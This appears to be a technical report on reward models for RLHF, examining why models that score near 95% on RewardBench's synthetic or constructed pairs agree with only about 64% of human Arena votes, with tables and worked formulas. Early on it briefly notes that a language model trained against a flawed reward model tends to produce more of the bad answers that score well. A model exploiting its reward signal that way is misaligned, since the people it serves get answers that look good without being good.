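# Why reward models that do well on synthetic preference data agree less with human judgments

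## What a reward model is and where its labels come from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers need such a score because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most of what people ask. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check whether a letter of apology has the right tone. People can usually say which of two letters they prefer, though, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score answers that no one has compared.

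The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty term keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want. No person reads the answers during this last step, so if the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, the language model will tend to produce more of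 it.

A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which do extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

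### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model consists of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. To connect that number with the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

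P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the difference matters: adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

An example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows the arithmetic, with made-up scores. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Suppose a labeller chose A because the prompt asked for two species, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The formula puts the probability that A wins at 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31.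 Training raises A's score relative to B's. When A leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. When A leads by 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

If the labeller had chosen B, the same formula would have pushed the scores the other way, because it has no term for quality. A reward model learns to predict labels, so it matches human judgment only as closely as the labels do.

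Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the lead does not count, so the ocean pair is an error at the start of training and a success once A scores even slightly higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, used this measure for RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, and most later benchmarks report it too. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model stands in for what people want, and its accuracy on a test set stands in for how well it will work in training.

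### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Researchers call preference data "synthetic" when a model wrote the answers, when a model supplied the label, or when someone built the pair in a way that determines which answer wins. The first sense doesn't distinguish one kind of data from another, because models write the answers in nearly all preference data today, including the data that people label. In this report, the term depends on who or what decides the winner, so "synthetic preference data" means pairs in which the labels, the construction or both come from models rather than human raters.

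In February 2025, for example, Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem used tidy rhyming couplets to describe a fish with a hopeful view of its bowl. The other rhymed more loosely and played on the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Both poems do what the prompt asked, and neither is more correct than the other.

A person could label the pair by voting. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A visitor who asked for the goldfish poem and voted for the couplets would create a human-labelled pair. The pair would also be natural, meaning that both answers came from models in ordinary use, with no planted error and no winner fixed in advance. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models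 for RLHF*, gathered 16,038 such pairs from 6,120 voters for a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They exclude ties when computing accuracy.

To get a model-made label for the same pair, a developer shows both poems to a language model, asks which is better and records the reply. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaces people's votes on about 155,000 Arena pairs with a language model's verdicts. The verdicts matched the votes 68.12% of the time, so the replacement changed the label on nearly one pair in three.

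Labeling a constructed pair requires no judgment of taste. Lambert asked GPT-4.5 for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then for one without that condition. Both poems are paired with the first prompt, so the poem that meets the condition is the chosen answer and the other is the rejected one. A few lines of code can confirm the label. Developers also build pairs this way from correct and buggy versions of a program, or from a strong model's answer and a much weaker model's answer. RewardBench contains both of these types.

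### Why developers let models do the labelling

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) instructed to say which of two answers is better. One influential instruction comes from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the length and order of the answers, and explain its reasoning before choosing A, B or a tie.

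The UltraFeedback dataset made this kind of labelling popular. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that the preference data then publicly available was either small or limited to a few tasks, because human labelling takes money, time and knowledge. They collected 63,967 prompts, had four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 answer each one, and had GPT-4 score the answers. To make the scores more consistent, they split quality into four aspects (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), defined each score from 1 to 5, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once and required a written reason for every score. This produced about 340,000 pairs, while the largest human-labelled set in their comparison had about 118,000.

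The model-made labels were also fairly useful for predicting what people prefer. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it reached an average pairwise accuracy of 66.8% on four human-labelled datasets. Adding human-labelled training data raised the average to 71.0%, but it helped mainly on more data of the same kind. Nearly all of the gain came on the three datasets whose own training data had been added, while accuracy on the fourth rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

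Price is the most obvious reason for the change. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Model labels are also faster to get. A typical contract with a labelling company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early work, whereas a developer can rerun an LLM judge whenever the instructions change.

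Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-made labels have low noise and high bias. People differ from one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day, but many of these variations cancel out over a large dataset. An LLM judge's choices vary less, but if it favors longer answers, it does so on pair after pair, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn that bias too.

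Lambert writes that most of the popular open datasets for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, take their labels from a model. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, used no judge and instead took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. LLM annotators are also common in research on collecting preference data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of which answer pairs are most worth labelling, uses one in place of people so that the experiments can be large and repeatable.

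Researchers still use human labels, however. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares spending the same budget on human preference data and on pairs labelled by a 32-billion-parameter model, so researchers still treat the choice as open. Other teams combine the two. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people label a small set under strict rules, then used those labels to guide LLM judges, and ended with 26 million pairs. According to Lambert, the balance of human and model-made labels behind the largest companies' latest models is unknown, though the industry still regards human data as a major competitive advantage.

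### Reward models that write out a judgment

An LLM judge can also serve as the reward model, and developers can train it for that purpose. It is then called a generative reward model, and it writes an assessment before giving a verdict or a score. Some generative reward models compare two answers, while others, such as the one in *CE-RM* (2026), score one answer at a time.

Mahan and colleagues measured how much written reasoning and training each increase a judge's agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The untrained model agreed on 52.25% of pairs when it answered without reasoning, hardly better than guessing, and on 67.75% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Training on preference pairs raised agreement to 73.9%. This matched a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data, and the trained judge did better than that model on pairs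 unlike the training data. On the ocean question, the untrained judge credited the longer answer with a more comprehensive list, while the trained judge wrote that the user had asked for two species and picked "Dolphin and shark."

In the larger experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models that reasoned before judging also beat models that answered at once, at every size studied. *CE-RM* describes a broader move towards training such models by reinforcement learning, which suits the task because a verdict on a labelled pair is easy to check. But that training counts a verdict as correct if it matches the label. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so the 73.9% that Mahan and colleagues report is a rate of agreement with GPT-4. A model that reasons at length can learn another model's preferences as readily as a simpler one can.

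### The puzzle

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large open reward model, picks the right answer in 95.1% of RewardBench cases, according to Liu and colleagues. Its accuracy is 64.2% on the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected for PPE.

There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Constructed pairs may be easy, since an answer with a planted bug or from a much weaker model is easy to tell from a good one. Model-made labels may encode the preferences of the LLM judge, which differ somewhat from those of the people who use chatbots. Reward models may rely on surface cues, such as length or formatting, that predict the label without making the answer better, and their developers may have fitted them to the benchmark. Finally, human votes are noisy: two people who read the same pair often disagree, so no reward model could match every vote.

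## How large the gap is

Human votes make up one half of PPE. For this half, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 Arena comparisons so that 20 chat models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and anything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, then drew the benchmark's 16,038 pairs from what remained. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, were popular and did well on Arena. Frick and colleagues favoured models that had already gone through RLHF because they expected their answers to be harder for reward models to score.

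The 6,120 voters cast fewer than three votes each on average. They judged answers to their own prompts, so they knew what the answers were for, but nobody else checked their choices. The prompts span more than 121 languages, and 55% are in English. About a third count as hard prompts and about a sixth as mathematics.

When Frick and colleagues released the benchmark in 2024, nothing they tested agreed with as many as 70% of the votes. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%, GPT-4o as an LLM judge reached 67.7%, and a panel of several judges reached 68.6%. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 59.8%, which was better than Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%) and an early version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56.6%).

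No single kind of prompt accounts for these low averages. Athene-RM-70B scored between 66.4% and 68.6% on hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction-following, coding and mathematics. The highest score by any system in any of these five categories was 73.6%, by the panel of judges on mathematics.

A reward model with low pairwise accuracy can still rank chat models much as people do. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 chat models, and compared that ranking with the voters' ranking. The early Skywork model had the lowest accuracy, but its ranking correlated at 0.95 with the voters', slightly above the 0.93 of Athene-RM-70B. Errors on single pairs can cancel out when each chat model appears in more than a thousand pairs, but they do not cancel in the same way when a developer uses the reward model to choose between two particular answers.

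### The same models on both benchmarks

The table below gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench and on the PPE votes. The figures for Athene-RM-8B and WildReward-8B come from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | PPE votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | reward model | 95.1 | 64.2 | 30.9 |
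| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 95.0 | 62.4 | 32.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | reward model | 94.3 | 63.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | reward model | 93.9 | 64.2 | 29.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | reward model | 93.1 | 62.2 | 30.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 90.4 | 60.6 | 29.8 |
| Athene-RM-8B | reward model | 84.8 | 64.6 | 20.2 |
| WildReward-8B | reward model | 86.0 | 62.5 | 23.5 |
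| J1-Llama-70B | generative reward model | 93.3 | 66.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | generative reward model | 88.5 | 65.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 86.7 | 67.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 84.2 | 67.3 | 16.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | reward model | 93.7 | 70.6 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 96.4 | 77.3 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | reward model | 97.8 | 79.8 | 18.0 |

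The models in the first six rows, including INF-ORM, all score about 30 points lower on the human votes than on RewardBench. The gap is much smaller for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which score 8 to 11 points below INF-ORM on RewardBench but more than 3 points above it on the human votes.

The first six rows are not independent findings, however. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model or learned from very similar data. INF-ORM, for example, was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, with an added label from GPT-4o for how much better each chosen answer is, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). If models learn preferences from those pairs that people do not share, several rows of the table will show the same fault.

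### The best scores so far

The last three rows are the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on their own collection of 26 million pairs. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 65.3% on the PPE votes, higher than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, although it scores ten points lower on RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version reaches 77.3%. An experimental version reaches 79.8% after further training on pairs that Liu and colleagues had discarded and then restored with the labels reversed. No other developer's model in the table scores above 68%.

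These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The Qwen and Llama versions have the same size and learned from the same data, yet they differ by 6.7 points, so a large part of the advantage depends on the underlying language model and not only on the preference data. The PPE votes have also been public since 2024, and Liu and colleagues collected their pairs from more than 40 public sources. Frick and colleagues warned that benchmark data could leak into training sets and recommended collecting fresh votes from time to time, though this general risk isn't evidence that a leak happened here.

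In one recent test, the 77.3% agreement with Arena voters did not carry over to a different group of people with a different task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used the same Llama version on 291 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had a clear preference. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the user. The reward model agreed with people on only 52.9% of the pairs. It picked the answer that used the facts 81.1% of the time, while people picked it 45.0% of the time, so always choosing the other answer would have scored 55.0%. Removing the stored facts from the reward model's input raised its accuracy to 58.8%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about six points, and prompts that contain stored facts may be unlike anything in the training data.

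The other new reward models of 2026 score close to the older ones. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on 186,000 reactions from real users, such as a follow-up message that points out a mistake. A language model sorted the reactions by how satisfied the user seemed. WildReward reached 62.5% on the PPE votes, no better than models trained on conventional preference pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a design that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer because people disagree about quality. Its two models scored 62.5% and 63.0%.

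Open reward models typically agree with a little over 60% of the votes, and only the Skywork-Reward-V2 series agrees with well over 70%. The figures for LLM judges are out of date, because they are for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 whose developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Other test sets with human labels

The drop appears both on Arena votes and on test sets with other raters, so Arena's visitors are probably not the only cause. The size of the drop varies a great deal.

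The lowest scores come from creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test set in which neither text in a pair is supposed to contain an objective error. Twenty language models wrote stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Pairs were kept only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. That left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

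Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, hardly better than guessing, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench and report a 42-point drop. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models. One of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, and its English scores match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model allows a fairer comparison. It scored 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese, while version 0.2 of that model scores 93.1% on RewardBench.

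RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model, did far better than the others, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning it writes before each verdict. But reasoning alone does not explain the result, because two other RM-R1 models also write out their reasoning and scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. OpenAI's o3, an LLM judge that reasons at length, scored 48.1%.

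*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where members respond to a shared prompt, and it uses readers' upvotes as the label. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, so each label reflects many readers, whereas a PPE label reflects one. The upvote counts in a pair had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner had to be the later post, so that it could not have won by being online for longer. Fein and colleagues also dropped pairs until the longer story won only half the time. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of pairs. Even after training on 43,827 similar pairs from the same forum, reward models reached only 78%.

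*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent comparison. It tests six open reward models on LitBench, HelpSteer3 and WQ-Arena. HelpSteer3 contains people's comparisons of answers to many kinds of task in several languages, and WQ-Arena contains 1,959 Arena votes about writing. The scores are percentages.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRRM-14B | 79.1 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
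| RM-R1-14B | 76.4 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 76.4 | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 74.6 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| CE-RM-4B | 73.4 | 57.4 | 52.8 |
| Average | 75.7 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

People supplied the labels in all three columns, yet the averages differ by almost 19 points. The reward models that agree with three in four HelpSteer3 labels do little better than chance on Arena votes about writing. Training on human data helps somewhat. A 12-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained partly on HelpSteer3 and LitBench data scored 77.7%, 69.6% and 65.2% on the three sets. They include the six outside models only for reference, because those models were trained on different data and some may have seen material similar to one of the test sets.

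How often a reward model agrees with people therefore depends on who the people are, what they are judging and how the researchers chose the pairs. The 64% agreement rate on PPE lies between the results for HelpSteer3 and those for creative writing.

### What differs besides the labels

It is tempting to read the difference of about 30 points between RewardBench and PPE as the effect of replacing synthetic labels with human ones. But the two benchmarks differ in several other ways at once:

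- **Prompts.** PPE's prompts come from Arena visitors, and 45% are in languages other than English. RewardBench is an English benchmark that combines prompts from existing test sets.
- **Answers.** The answers in PPE come from 20 strong chat models, while many RewardBench pairs are constructed.
- **Subject mix.** RewardBench has four parts: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Its safety pairs test whether a reward model favours refusing a dangerous request, while Frick and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of PPE.
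- **Labels.** A PPE label is one visitor's vote, while people checked many of RewardBench's labels by hand.

The choice of models also complicates the comparison. Most of the reward models in the first table are well known because they did well on RewardBench, where ArmoRM and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model each ranked first when released. A top score on a test is usually due in part to luck or a close fit with that test, so the top model will tend to do worse on another test, whoever supplies the labels. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not become prominent through RewardBench, and their gaps are among the smallest in the table.

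ArmoRM's score drops about as much on the other half of PPE, which uses no human votes. Frick and colleagues took questions with checkable answers from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. They had a language model answer each question 32 times, used a program to mark every answer right or wrong, and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model. ArmoRM picked the right answer in only 61% of the pairs, close to its 60.6% on the human votes and about 30 points below its RewardBench score. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model on this half, managed 69%. A drop of about 30 points can therefore occur without human labels, when both answers come from the same model and the mistakes are ones it made on its own. Human labels may still account for part of the drop on the votes, since a reward model can fail on the two halves for different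 reasons.

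## First explanation: constructed pairs are too easy

The answers that a reward model scores in practice tend to be similar. During RLHF they all come from the language model being trained, and in best-of-N selection they all come from one model answering one prompt. Frick and colleagues argue that constructed pairs don't reproduce these conditions. Benchmark builders may damage a good answer to make the rejected one, or alter the prompt so that a model answers the wrong question. Either way, they choose what the mistakes look like and where they occur. A reward model can catch such mistakes reliably and still be poor at ranking similar answers, such as eight decent cover letters.

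If this explanation is right, INF-ORM may score 95.1% on RewardBench and 64.2% on the PPE votes because the first test is easy and the second is hard, not because human and model preferences differ.

### Where RewardBench's answers come from

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench's 2,985 pairs from the subsets below.

| Part | Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
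| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci-003 |
| Chat | MT-Bench Easy | 28 | GPT-4's score: 10 | GPT-4's score: 1 |
| Chat | MT-Bench Medium | 40 | GPT-4's score: 9 | GPT-4's score: 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | GPT-4's score: 7 or 8 | GPT-4's score: 5 or 6 |
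| Chat Hard | LLMBar Natural | 100 | better answer from an existing test | worse answer from an existing test |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar Adversarial (four subsets) | 319 | follows the prompt | reads well but misses the prompt |
| Safety | Refusals (two subsets) | 200 | refusal by GPT-3.5 | harmful answer by Dolphin |
| Safety | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | refusal | compliance |
| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | compliance | refusal |
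| Safety | Do Not Answer | 136 | harmless answer | harmful answer |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack (six languages) | 984 | working code | code with a bug |
| Reasoning | PRM Math | 447 | reference solution by a person | wrong solution by a version of GPT-4 |

The objection applies best to the chat part. Most of it comes from AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. GPT-4 Turbo wins 97.7% of these comparisons and Alpaca 7B wins 26.5%. Even the Hard subset pairs answers from a model that wins 95.0% with answers from one that wins 50.0%. In MT-Bench, Lambert and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 scored lowest were often gibberish or repetitive text.

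Several people then checked the chat pairs by hand. They threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench pairs, and from AlpacaEval they dropped, for example, two chocolate chip cookie recipes that both contained errors. They were told not to skip a pair for being hard, since that would make the benchmark artificially easy. Such a check removes wrong labels, but it can't narrow the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. In MT-Bench Hard, the two answers differed mostly in style, such as short against long, and the checkers accepted GPT-4's ranking if there was some reason for it. These 37 pairs are probably the closest thing in RewardBench to an Arena vote.

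Some of the other constructed pairs were hard, at least at first. In the adversarial LLMBar subsets, the rejected answer is often a fluent reply to a slightly different request. Starling-RM-34B, one of the better reward models of early 2024, picked the right answer in 91.9% of the MT-Bench Hard pairs but in only 31.3% of the pairs whose rejected answer came from a neighbouring prompt, far below the 50% expected from guessing. ArmoRM scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Later models closed most of this gap. INF-ORM averaged 95.1% over the four parts, so it must have scored at least 80% on Chat Hard.

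Besides the wide gap in quality, many of the pairs contain clues to how they were made. In the refusal subsets, GPT-3.5 wrote every chosen answer, and Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mistral 7B, wrote every rejected one. In PRM Math, people wrote the chosen solutions and a model wrote the rejected ones. A reward model that could tell human-written solutions from model-written ones would score 100% on PRM Math without checking the steps. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain such misleading cues.

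The errors also come in a few recognisable kinds. In the XSTest pairs, the rejected answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with one that the model should refuse. When no model had refused a harmless XSTest prompt, the builders inserted the stock refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Many code pairs differ in only one or two tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. These bugs are not obvious, and scores on the reasoning part ranged from 35% to 97%, but a reward model trained on many pairs of the same kind can learn to spot them.

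Lambert and colleagues tried to remove length as a clue in the AlpacaEval Length subset, where the two models' answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on this subset, which suggests that the difference in quality was obvious enough without that clue.

### How much difficulty alone could explain

Suppose that the chosen answer in every pair is truly better by an amount d. The reward model's score difference equals d plus random noise, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The reward model picks the right answer whenever the sum is above zero, so

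accuracy = P(d + noise > 0) = Φ(d/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is twice s, accuracy is 98%. If d is 0.35 times s, accuracy is 64%. The reward model is the same in both cases and every label is correct. Only the distance between the answers has changed.

INF-ORM's scores correspond to a d/s of about 1.65 on RewardBench and 0.36 on PPE. If its noise were the same on both benchmarks, the quality gap in a typical PPE pair would be a little over a fifth of the gap in a typical RewardBench pair. That seems possible, since PPE's 20 chat models were all popular and strong. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard pairs can produce the same average accuracy. If 29% of the pairs had a gap of 2s and the answers in the rest were equally good, accuracy would again be about 64%.

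The formula shows that difficulty could produce a gap of this size, but not that it did, because every accuracy above 50% corresponds to some value of d/s and neither benchmark measures d separately.

A pair can also be easy when its two responses are nearly identical, because the noise is small. If two programs differ in only one token, whatever the reward model has learned to favour in their style or layout adds about the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Two programs that a model wrote separately differ in many ways besides the bug, and all of those differences can push the scores apart.

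### Checks against the PPE data

The half of PPE with checkable answers tests this point because it contains no planted errors. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning part, which weights code and mathematics equally, so it must have scored at least 94% on each. On PPE, it picked the correct program in 54% of the coding pairs and the correct solution in 71% of the mathematics pairs.

The coding figure is harder to interpret, however, because the correct programs in the PPE pairs were usually the shorter ones. A rule that always picks the longer program would be right in only 31% of these pairs. A reward model that favours longer programs would do badly on them even when the gap in quality is wide.

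For the human votes, Frick and colleagues report accuracy separately on a subset of "similar responses". Accuracy there is nearly the same as on all the votes, whereas it would be clearly lower if close calls were the main problem. Athene-RM-70B scores 66.6% on all the votes and 65.8% on the similar pairs, ArmoRM scores 60.6% and 60.0%, and the early Skywork 8-billion-parameter model scores 62.4% and 62.8%. No system's accuracy changes by much more than two points. In the formula, d/s for Athene-RM-70B falls only from 0.43 to 0.41.

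This result is only weak evidence against the explanation. Frick and colleagues don't define "similar", and two answers may share their wording or length while one is much better than the other. Most PPE pairs may also be close already, in which case a subset of them could not be much closer.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the models' ranking changes. In the formula, d depends only on the pairs and s only on the reward model, so a model with less noise should win on every benchmark, easy or hard. Yet INF-ORM beats GPT-4o on RewardBench and loses to it on the votes. Harder pairs could shrink INF-ORM's lead but not reverse it, so the two benchmarks must also differ in some other way, such as which qualities earn the preferred label or how familiar each model is with the kind of pair.

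### A harder benchmark without human votes

If constructed pairs are too easy, one remedy is to construct harder ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. These domains are factuality, precise instruction-following (for example, answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, and focus, which means staying on the question. The sixth, ties, contains prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one.

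Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of this drop occurs because a reward model has to pick the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, which means winning three comparisons instead of one. If it wins each comparison 94.3% of the time and the errors are independent, it wins all three with probability 0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943, or about 84%. The table applies this calculation to five models, using the RewardBench scores that Liu and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

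| Model | RewardBench | Expected with four answers | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 85.7 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 falls by 19 points, and the change in format accounts for about 10 of them. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks cover different subjects and the ties domain has its own scoring rule. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same right answer appears in all three comparisons. If the reward model scores that answer too low, it may get all three comparisons wrong, which concentrates the errors on fewer prompts. Giving each answer its own noise, as in the formula above, raises the expected score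 from 84% to about 87%. The format would then explain 7 points of the fall, leaving 12 for harder material or some other cause.

For one of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, choosing among four answers instead of two can account for the whole fall in score. The model scored 78.8% on RewardBench and 60.0% on RewardBench 2, where the expected score is 49% if errors are independent and 59% if each answer has its own noise. Another of their models scored 89.3% and 69.5%, and the second score is below the 71% and 77% expected under those two assumptions. The unexplained part of the fall seems to grow with the RewardBench score. Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that some of those models may have been fitted to the first RewardBench, a possibility discussed under the third explanation.

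Results by domain better support the view that planted errors are easy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 96.9% on safety and 91.7% on focus. Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers for focus by having a language model rewrite the prompt slightly, so that the answers missed the original question. For some of the safety prompts, they used instructions that led models to comply when they should have refused. The same reward model scored 67.2% on mathematics and 37.5% on precise instruction-following, where the wrong answers are mistakes that models made without any such prompting.

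If the noise is independent for each answer, 37.5% accuracy at picking the right answer out of four corresponds to about 62% on pairs. This is close to the reward model's 63.6% on the PPE votes, even though a program, rather than voters, decided which of the four answers met the instruction. A single model wrote all four answers to each prompt, and people confirmed that meeting the instruction had not made the right answer worse in other ways.

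These domains differ in subject as well as in how the errors arose, but Malik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error within factuality. They got some wrong answers by telling a model to make subtle factual mistakes, and others by giving it the plain prompt and keeping the answers that were wrong. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The final benchmark still contains slightly more induced mistakes, because there were too few natural ones to use alone.

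In the same experiment, taking all four answers from one model made the factuality task neither clearly harder nor clearly easier than mixing answers from several. This eases the worry about different authors for RewardBench 2, where any of the models may have written the right answer or a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about subsets of the first RewardBench in which the chosen answer always comes from the same author.

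RewardBench 2's labels come from programs, hand-checked majority votes among model answers, written rules for safety, and two LLM judges that had to agree. None of the labels records which answer a person preferred, so a test can become much harder while its labels are still based on correctness.

### Why researchers still construct pairs

Lambert and colleagues hold that a good reward model should always choose the better answer when it is better for a factual or otherwise clear reason. The highest possible score is then 100%, and every error is a definite failure. With single human votes, nobody can say in advance which disagreements are errors by the reward model. Malik and colleagues chose checkable answers over votes for a related reason, which is that a benchmark that rewards agreement with particular people encourages developers to train for those people's tastes. They even left out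 some types of safety prompt because people disagree about how a model should respond to them.

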